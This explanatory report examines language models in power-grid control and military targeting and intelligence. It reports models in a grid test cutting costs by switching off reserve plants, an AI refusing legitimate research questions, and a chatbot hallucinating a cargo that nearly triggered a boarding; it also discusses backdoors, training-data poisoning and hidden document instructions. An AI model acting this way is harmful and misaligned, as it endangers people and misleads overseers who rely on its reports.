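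The remedy is simple for single outages. The test grid has 246 lines and transformers, and one ordinary power-flow simulation takes about 0.02 seconds, so a program could remove each in turn in about five seconds, without a language model to decide where to look (optimising the dispatch after each outage would take longer). Testing every pair of simultaneous outages is much slower. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs, which even at 0.02 seconds each would keep one processor busy for more than eleven days. Someone or something has to choose which pairs to test, and a model that chose well would be useful. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests this ability by having agents search for dangerous pairs on a 39-bus grid. A hidden program recalculates the physics and deducts points when an agent reports that a dangerous grid is safe, which the benchmark calls a "false-safe" result.

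Konjicija and Peleš also set a trick task. They asked the models to lower the cost of running a grid by adjusting the output of its generators, although the dispatch was already the cheapest. Two models reported that they could find no improvement. The other two cut the cost by more than a third by switching plants off, which was possible because the grid had a lot of spare capacity running. Switching off that capacity leaves less protection if a plant fails, and an operator who saw only the saving might miss this. Konjicija and Peleš call the results encouraging and very preliminary, and expect that better reference material would correct most of these errors.

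A model can also write the optimisation program and leave a solver to run it. *ProOPF* (2026) has 121 such tasks from four power engineers, and grades a program by comparing its result with the result of the engineers' version. The comparison matters because a solver can give the right answer to the wrong problem. If a model omitted circuit outages from the program for the town, the solver would return $5,000, which is correct only if outages are ignored.

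Some designers restrict what the model may do. In Shamseldein's agent, ordinary software detects questions about how much power a site can accept and sends them straight to a simulation, so that the model can't invent a figure. The agent also attaches a warning to any answer whose numbers don't come from a calculation. The model, DeepSeek-V3, interpreted all 50 test requests correctly but chose the right tool for only 84% of them. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin (2026)* places stricter limits on an assistant for transmission control rooms. Software outside the model enforces the operating rules, and every number on the operator's screen comes directly from the simulator. The rules held with four different models but failed when the researchers removed the outer software, which suggests that the protection came from that software rather than the models.

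### What grid companies use today

Grid operators mostly use AI for narrower jobs. According to RAND, they use it to monitor lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that makes forecasts and gives operators real-time recommendations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a forecasting partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility.

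Other projects deal with the queue of new power plants and data centres waiting for a connection. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for this purpose. Google is working on the queue with PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Connection studies take months or years, so engineers have time to check a model's work. In a paper about its own trials, PJM (2024) judged that AI had enormous potential but would take time to fulfil it.

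Language models for the control room are at an earlier stage. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, has proposed an assistant called eGridGPT. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another government laboratory, and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools in a replica control centre, such as tools to help operators decide where to shut off power during wildfires. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* gives hallucination as the reason for combining language models with explicit knowledge of physics. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also paying for operator support tools through its Genesis Mission. Other researchers have proposed foundation models trained on grid data instead of text. None of these organisations reports letting a language model set the output of generators on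 a live grid.

### Whether AI could prevent blackouts

The strongest argument for using AI on grids sooner is that blackouts kill people. A power failure across Spain and Portugal in April 2025 lasted about ten hours and caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in damage. David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, argues in AI Frontiers that AI could help prevent such events by monitoring all of a grid's data at once and responding to an overload within milliseconds. He adds that operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants running and waste renewable energy. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand.

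Dalrymple wrote while the Spanish authorities were still investigating the blackout, and nobody has shown that an AI system would have stopped it. A language model might help to prevent blackouts by finding weak points weeks in advance, but it is too slow to respond when a line is about to trip. A protective relay acts in a fraction of a second. In Konjicija and Peleš's tests, a single call to a language model took 20 to 30 seconds, and GPT-5.4 typically needed more than three minutes for a *PS-HalluBench* question about limits. Dalrymple wants narrow systems, built with the help of general models, that would go into service only after a separate program had checked a mathematical proof of their safety.

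RAND's figures also come from narrow systems, which a bar on foundation models would not affect. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial buildings more than doubled the grid's reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A system that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

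In thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators, the same institute found that performance began to slip as more operators acquired AI. Those with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and the others had trouble understanding and responding to their unexpected moves. Testing each operator's system separately would miss this hazard, because every system could pass while the grid as a whole became less stable.

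### The rules for AI in control rooms

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. A company that breaches a standard faces penalties whether or not it meant to. According to Mondaq's (2026) legal summary for power generators, it's less clear whether a company would face the same enforcement for a violation caused by an AI system as for one caused by a human decision. NERC has also published a paper on AI in real-time operations, but it isn't binding.

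NERC's cybersecurity standards may be a bigger obstacle to using language models than its reliability standards. Any system with access to the grid's critical computers has to meet strict requirements for controlling access, testing for weaknesses and managing changes. Companies may find these hard to meet when a model changes often or runs with little human oversight, according to Mondaq. Running a fixed copy of the model on the company's own computers would avoid much of the problem.

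CISA's December 2025 guidance against letting language models make safety decisions is advice, so a grid company can legally ignore it. A dispatch assistant could also follow the guidance if the operator made the decision and a conventional program checked the limits.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Providers of such systems must assess them against the law's requirements, document them and make human oversight possible. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, The National Law Review reported. A model that could open circuit breakers to protect the grid would probably count as high-risk. Whether an assistant that only suggests a cheaper dispatch also counts may depend on whether its failure could endanger people. A thorough contingency check would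 strengthen the case that it couldn't.

As of August 2026, no American state utility regulator had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. The regulator asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI and expected to hold a workshop in October. Its questions cover forecasting, procurement and planning, so a company could answer all of them without describing what its operators ask a language model during a shortage. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", Utility Dive reports.

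## Language models in military targeting and planning

A grid controller can run a proposed dispatch through a contingency-analysis program before using it, but an officer can't check a proposed target this way, because no program can calculate whether a warehouse holds rockets or flour. The officer has to go back to the photographs, intercepted calls and reports behind the proposal, and AI may have selected, translated or summarised those too.

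### From intelligence to a strike

The kill chain is the military term for the steps of an attack, from detecting a target to assessing the result (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *What is the kill chain*). Suppose a drone films a lorry that may be carrying rockets. The table combines uses of AI from several armed forces.

| Step | What happens to the lorry | Older AI | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
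| Find | An analyst or a program picks it out of hours of video | Image recognition | Translating intercepted messages |
| Fix | Analysts establish where it is and what it carries | Image recognition | Putting intelligence reports into plain language |
| Track | A drone follows it to a warehouse | Image recognition | No clear role |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon and estimate the harm to people nearby, and a commander approves | Systems that list people or buildings to attack | Recommending targets, though the evidence for this is weaker |
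| Engage | An aircraft fires | Guidance software | No clear role |
| Assess | Analysts compare images from before and after | Image recognition | No clear role |

The AI Now Institute's visual project *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (August 2026) illustrates how AI is changing each part of this process. The institute made it with Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm. In a Democracy Now! interview about the project, also titled *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf said the reality is a series of different algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws, rather than the single killer robot people tend to picture.

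If four programs in a row were each right 90% of the time, and nobody caught any errors, all four would be right only about 66% of the time. This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be. For example, a mistranslated phone call could persuade an analyst that a blurred shape on a lorry is a rocket. A good analyst could also notice that the call and the picture don't match, and stop the attack.

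### What officials have confirmed

US officials have confirmed that their forces use language models, but have said much less about what the models do. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025, the department has also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers.

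After the war with Iran began in February 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Fox News reported this as official confirmation in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, but Cooper did not specify whether the tools were language models.

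Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that Claude put intelligence reports into plain language inside Maven, the US military's targeting platform. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the Pentagon had confirmed using Claude through Maven to make targeting decisions. The difference matters because an officer can ignore a poor summary more easily than a ranked list of targets. In a memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology "in our warfighting systems" during active operations. The memo is firmer evidence and confirms that Claude was in such systems, but it doesn't explain what Claude did there.

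Unnamed sources in a news story claimed that AI helped to plan the air attacks on Iran, according to the AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*. Nobody has established whether AI played any part in the worst known mistake of the war, the American strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* reports that the strike killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Within days, reporters and members of Congress were asking whether Claude had chosen the school. Khlaaf, who put the number of dead at 160, said the cause was still unclear.

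An earlier case suggests that the public may never learn whether AI helped to select a target. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an American official said at the time that the military was using computer vision to find possible threats and that Maven had become "exceptionally critical". The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family condolences. But when Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had helped to select the target, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing". That system used image recognition, not a language model, but with either technology, engineers can't measure how often a tool contributes to wrongful deaths if nobody records when officers used it.

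Israel's use of language models in Gaza has produced one documented error. Khlaaf described an Associated Press investigation that found the Israeli military was using such models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case, a model translated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list before officers caught the mistake. Israel's better-known systems, Gospel and Lavender, are not foundation models, so the deaths that critics attribute to them provide little evidence of how often language models make mistakes.

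### The case for speed

In the Second World War, staff could take weeks or months to turn aerial photographs into a file on a target, according to Newcastle University (2026). That pace was far too slow by the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq was firing Scud missiles from mobile launchers in the desert. The US military has been shortening the process ever since. A Georgetown University investigation in 2024 found that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used AI to do the intelligence work of 2,000.

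Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets because it can analyze data much faster than people, Task & Purpose reports. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, a distinction close to the one between advisory and control uses. Faster analysis can also protect soldiers and civilians if it locates a launcher before the launcher fires.

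Supporters such as Robert Work also expect AI to misidentify fewer targets than people do. Software could compare a proposed target with every earlier report on the building, which an overworked analyst may not have time to do. But nobody has published a trial in which language models and human staff judged the same targets under realistic conditions.

Khlaaf puts the models' basic accuracy at 30 to 60% and, given that inaccuracy, calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". That range can't apply to every targeting task, since translating a clear sentence is much easier than inferring from a phone record whether a man is a fighter. Her objection to speed is stronger as a point about the time left for checking. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, retired Admiral Mark Montgomery said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them.

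In a hypothetical example, 5% of a thousand recommendations a day are wrong. If officers catch nine out of ten of those errors, they approve five wrong targets a day, and if they catch only half, they approve 25. Speed affects both the number of errors and the share officers catch, since it increases the number of recommendations and reduces the time to check each one. An earlier trial of Maven aimed for 1,000 decisions an hour, according to Vision of Humanity. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision.

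### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

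Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft from pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know who would switch and how this depended on what people knew about AI.

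People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make officers worse at catching the AI's errors by moving them from distrust to overconfidence.

Neither experiment measured how officers treat a language model in wartime. Skitka and colleagues tested students, Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public, and nobody in either study had to answer for a death. Fear of killing the wrong person might make an officer more careful, but exhaustion and a queue of other targets would have the opposite effect. A language model also explains its advice in fluent prose, which neither of the aids in these experiments did. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, warns in *Why the first AI war is still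 a human struggle* that reviewers increasingly confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it. He gives no data for this opinion, but armed forces could test it cheaply by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models create two dangers. An enemy could tamper with a model in ways that even a careful reviewer would have difficulty noticing, and the personal data in the models creates a separate risk. They criticize policymakers for concentrating on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For example, an American executive order of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Almost no existing model was that large, so the rule did not cover the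 models that armed forces were already adopting.

They argue that an enemy could use a model that anyone can buy to learn about people it wants to watch or kill. They say developers train commercial models on huge amounts of information about civilians, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers, and attackers can recover parts of this data by querying a model, without access to its parameters. Trying to delete someone's data from a trained model may not help, because researchers have shown that comparing the model before and after the deletion can reveal what the developer removed.

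Good evidence supports the first two steps, but the third is much more speculative, because an enemy that can buy the same records from a data broker gains little by extracting fragments of them from a chatbot. In the most relevant example in *Mind the Gap*, people used a face recognition service to find web pages about strangers, then used a language model to work out the strangers' names and jobs. Removing personal data from the model's training wouldn't have stopped them, because the personal information came from those pages.

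The argument about attacks is stronger. An enemy could plant false material on websites that developers use for training, or hide an instruction in a document later given to the model. A person paid to rate a model's answers could secretly reward bad ones. Armed forces normally trace every part of a critical system to its source, but they can't do this for billions of web pages and thousands of anonymous raters. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest keeping military systems separate from commercial models. They concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract its data.

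Their main prediction has since proved correct. In 2024 they wrote largely about proposals, such as Microsoft's suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help train battlefield systems. In February 2025, after the reports from Israel, Khlaaf spoke of the "first confirmation" that armies were using commercial models directly in war, in the AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (2025).

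The way Claude Gov is deployed partly addresses concerns about tampering. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't see, change or switch off the model once the military has installed it. The model stays the same until the military replaces it, so test results remain valid. These conditions don't protect against a backdoor that an enemy planted during training, which ordinary tests could easily miss if only a rare phrase triggered it.

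The Pentagon has also accepted part of the argument, though in a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic. Michael's memo describes AI models in general as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If both statements are true, they are reasons to test every vendor's model for tampering, not only Anthropic's.

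### What the Pentagon's rules require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban them, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, tests under realistic conditions, and in most cases approval by senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

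These requirements are demanding, but they apply only to weapons. A language model that suggests a target to an officer is not a weapon, so it doesn't need the senior officials' approval, even if the officer accepts every suggestion. For this reason, Khlaaf considers the distinction between such tools and autonomous weapons superficial.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the department each examine a new version of Claude for security and evaluate its behaviour before the department uses it. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. This is a better test than a general benchmark, and the comparison with people is necessary to assess the argument about human error. Outsiders would also need to know what error rate the department accepts to judge whether a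 model was good enough for targeting.

The department's other approvals concern information security. Before the dispute, the department had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and certified Claude's cloud service for sensitive unclassified information. These checks help protect secrets, but they don't show whether the model can tell a school from a barracks. The same is true of the security clearance for GenAI.mil, the department's internal platform, which opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. That clearance is adequate for drafting letters, but it gives no reason to rely on the same model in a targeting cell.

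Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of 9 January 2026 emphasizes speed and calls for the newest models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. Military exercises that don't include AI may face a budget review, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. Thirty days might be enough to rerun existing test cases on a new model, but it would be far too short to write those cases or to carry out the hazard analysis that the military's own standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires for a new system. The strategy also requires an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, a requirement that led to the department's break with Anthropic.

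### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked the company to remove all remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all except the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company also argued that AI made possible things that existing law did not foresee. A more reliable model might remove the first objection, but the second depends on what a government should be allowed to do.

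The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting the terms. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time, which he took as a demand for a role in approving operations. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under a law for goods essential to national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

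Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military up to six months to replace them. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The largest was an agreement from July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

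The two laws led to two court cases. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth's declaration, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

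On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought that the second law required it too.

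The majority relied partly on a safety argument. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the government feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A refusal in battle would be dangerous, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The department could have measured how often Claude Gov refused legitimate military requests, which would have been better evidence than an incident with a different product.

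On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. In the meantime, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises its clients in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that military contractors may have to stop using Claude in work for the department if it directs them to. The California injunction against the broader ban remains in force.

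### Whether a use limit can replace a safety test

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles part of an operational design domain, because it identifies a use for which the company does not consider its product ready. The maker is often the first to know that a product isn't ready for a particular use, and a buyer who learns this has good reason not to use it that way.

But the limit exists only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't see the military's prompts, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a news report or a whistleblower. The parties can also change the contract in an afternoon without any change in how well the model works. The limit also sets no accuracy standard for the uses it permits. An officer could have approved a target on Claude's recommendation without breaking either rule, whether Claude was right 99% of the time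 or 60%.

The Pentagon's preferred wording, "any lawful use," has the same gap. It settles who decides, and the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a reasonable case that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the public. AFPI adds that a supplier who can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm. But a lawful attack can still rest on a mistranslated phone call, and an officer can't use a rule about lawfulness to judge whether to trust the translation.

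A company's limit on how its model may be used is still worth having where no test exists. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warn that companies will stop setting such limits if the Pentagon can blacklist them for it. The Pentagon could make the limits largely unnecessary by setting a maximum error rate for each targeting task and having independent evaluators test whether every supplier's model meets it when used with the officers who would review its output. A company that thought its model was not ready could then point to the results, and the Pentagon could overrule it only by showing that the model had passed.

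## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot, and American officials discovered the error only when aircraft were already in the air to act on the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

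### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst who wrote the report worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees US special forces. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's story at length, the analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.

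The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military officials treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The claim was alarming because the United States had gone to war over its vow to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

All four of CNN's sources described the move to intercept the ship. Only two described the boarding party, and two described the aircraft, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the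 mistake, while other outlets mention only officials.

### What is still unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not give its destination either. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot judge how bad the mistake was. The chatbot's answer was absurd if the ship carried furniture, but a human expert might also have hesitated over a special steel with both civil and nuclear uses. One source called the report "entirely false", which would fit either case.

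CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. In most retellings, the chatbot pulled the secret intelligence from government databases, which would suggest a government system. In The Indian Express's version, the analyst entered the intelligence, so the chatbot could have been a public one, though typing secrets into a public chatbot would be a serious security breach. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the tool was GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon opened that platform for unclassified work.

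The distinction may matter little for accuracy. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The distinction matters more for an investigation, because the Pentagon buys from several suppliers and would need to know which supplier's model to test.

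How close the two countries came to fighting is a matter of opinion. The phrase "almost started a war" comes from a single source, apparently the one who also called the report entirely false. Some outlets went further. The New Republic wrote of World War III, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described a near attack on the ship, although the sources described a plan to board it.

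A boarding can turn violent. In April 2026 the US Navy stopped an Iranian-flagged cargo ship, the Touska, in the Gulf of Oman after its crew refused orders. President Trump said the navy had done so by "blowing a hole in the engine room", and suggested that the cargo was a gift from China, according to SAN's *Trump says ship seized by US had 'gift from China' for Iran*. The Chinese foreign ministry denied this. It might have reacted much more strongly if the Americans had boarded a Chinese ship and found nothing, but that doesn't make a war likely.

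The account comes entirely from unnamed people whose motives are unknown. Someone who opposes the rapid adoption of AI would have a reason to tell this story, and so would someone who preferred to blame a chatbot instead of a colleague. No official had publicly confirmed or denied the account when the story broke. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

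### The hazard and the barriers

A safety engineer would separate the chatbot's mistake from the hazard. The wrong identification was a hallucination, and it could not hurt anyone while it stayed on the analyst's screen. The hazard was an armed force setting out to board a foreign ship because of a false report. The harm would have been deaths during the boarding or in fighting afterwards. The operation would have been dangerous even if every aircraft and radio had worked perfectly.

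The table lists the barriers between the mistake and the harm and what each should have achieved. These barriers are a reconstruction, because the military has published no account of its procedures in this case.

| Barrier | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's own check | The analyst compares the chatbot's answer with the manifest | The analyst passed on a wrong answer; whether there was any check is unknown |
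| Review before release | A second person examines the claim and its evidence | Unknown, but the false claim went out |
| The wording of the report | Readers learn where the claim came from and how certain it is | Readers treated it as regular intelligence |
| Planning of the operation | Officials examine the evidence before they move forces | Aircraft were in the air before anyone found the error |
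| Final check before boarding | Officials examine the evidence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

The analyst may have asked the chatbot because the manifest was hard to interpret. If so, the analyst would also have struggled to judge the answer, and needed a specialist in nuclear materials. Habit may also have contributed. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, according to Defense One (2026). Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it.

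It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the report before its release. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before an operation. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, so a reviewer may have followed every applicable rule and still let the report through. A reviewer who read only the finished text would have seen nothing wrong with it.

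### How the standard format hid the doubt

The third barrier failed in a way peculiar to generative AI. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report as reliable. They have good reason to, because an analyst normally has to do some work before having anything to put in one. Here the analyst could produce the report without that work.

Someone reading a chatbot's answer in the chat sees the question above it, knows that a machine wrote it and may find a caveat at the end. Most of these warnings would have disappeared in the standard format. CNN's sources did not disclose the wording of the first answer, so it is an inference that the second use of AI removed any doubts it expressed. But officials discovered that AI had helped to produce the report only when they examined it closely, so this can't have been obvious from the report.

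The second use of AI also did not check the first. It was given the finding and asked to present it well, so even a flawless writing tool would have produced a clear, correctly formatted report of something untrue. An analyst who writes such a report by hand usually has to go back to the manifest to cite it, and may notice that the cargo doesn't fit the claim. Nobody designed this step as a safety barrier, so its loss would have gone unconsidered when software took over the writing.

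The planners might have checked sooner if the report had included a statement that a chatbot had identified the cargo. But that statement would lose its effect once most reports carried it. Including the relevant manifest entry, which a specialist could read in a minute, would be more useful.

### Why the last barrier held

It is harder to say whether the planners made a mistake. A ship keeps moving and aircraft can turn back, so it can be sensible to send aircraft while someone verifies the intelligence. The plan was sound if it required the final check.

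The most important open question about the episode is whether the military always re-examines the evidence before it boards a ship. If it does, its defence in depth worked, though with little time to spare. But if the check happened only because one person became suspicious, the next false report could get through when that person is away. Ynetnews writes that officials "decided" to scrutinise the report, which sounds more like a choice than a routine, but this is a newspaper's paraphrase and not conclusive evidence.

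One success is weak evidence. A method that has worked in its only trial has a two-in-three chance of working the next time, by the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use when nothing else is known. Those odds are too low for the last barrier before an armed boarding. The actual record may also be worse, since one source told CNN that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and errors that nobody catches are not counted.

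People made every decision. The analyst chose to ask the chatbot and circulate the result, and officials chose to send forces and later to stop. The chatbot only gave advice and drafted a document. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not have applied, because no weapon selected a target. A promise to keep a human in the loop would not have changed anything either. A source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how that person would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

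### An unfit model or skipped checks

The story caused alarm on social media, according to Raw Story's *'Truly alarming': Backlash erupts after false report 'almost started a war'* (2026). The story appeared while Washington was arguing about whether AI might escape human control, after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over that fear. CNN presented the ship as an example of a more immediate danger, that people will make major decisions based on false information from AI.

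To critics of military AI, the model was plainly unfit for the task. Language models are weakest on isolated facts, and the contents of one ship are an extreme example. Cargoes of nuclear parts are also very rare, which makes false alarms a problem even for a good model. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 cargoes contains such parts, and that a chatbot recognises every one of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent cargoes. About ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

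The result depends heavily on which ships the analyst asks about. If other intelligence had already raised suspicion about the ships, and one in 100 of them carried nuclear parts, about nine out of ten of the same chatbot's alarms would be correct. CNN's sources did not explain why the analyst was looking at this ship, and we can't tell from one known mistake how often the chatbot is wrong. The same calculation applies to human analysts, and nobody has published their error rate either.

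The other explanation is that people skipped ordinary checks that would also have caught a human mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* remarks that all users of AI know it sometimes produces false results, so an analyst had good reason to verify the answer. The way officials found the error supports this explanation. They looked at the underlying information and needed no special method for detecting hallucinations. They apparently did this while the aircraft were in the air, so the check can't have taken long.

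Errors can also get through without a chatbot's help, as they did in the February strike on the Iranian primary school. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were responsible. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that some of its systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This weakens the case against the chatbot, but it also weakens the claim that ordinary checks would have caught a human error about the ship, since they did not catch the error about the school.

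Skipped checks seem to explain more of the near miss than the AI tool's wrong answer does, because that answer became dangerous only when several people acted on it without looking at the manifest. But the tool contributed to the skipped checks. It let the analyst get a conclusion without studying the evidence and a finished report without writing one, which left fewer chances to notice the mistake. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said.

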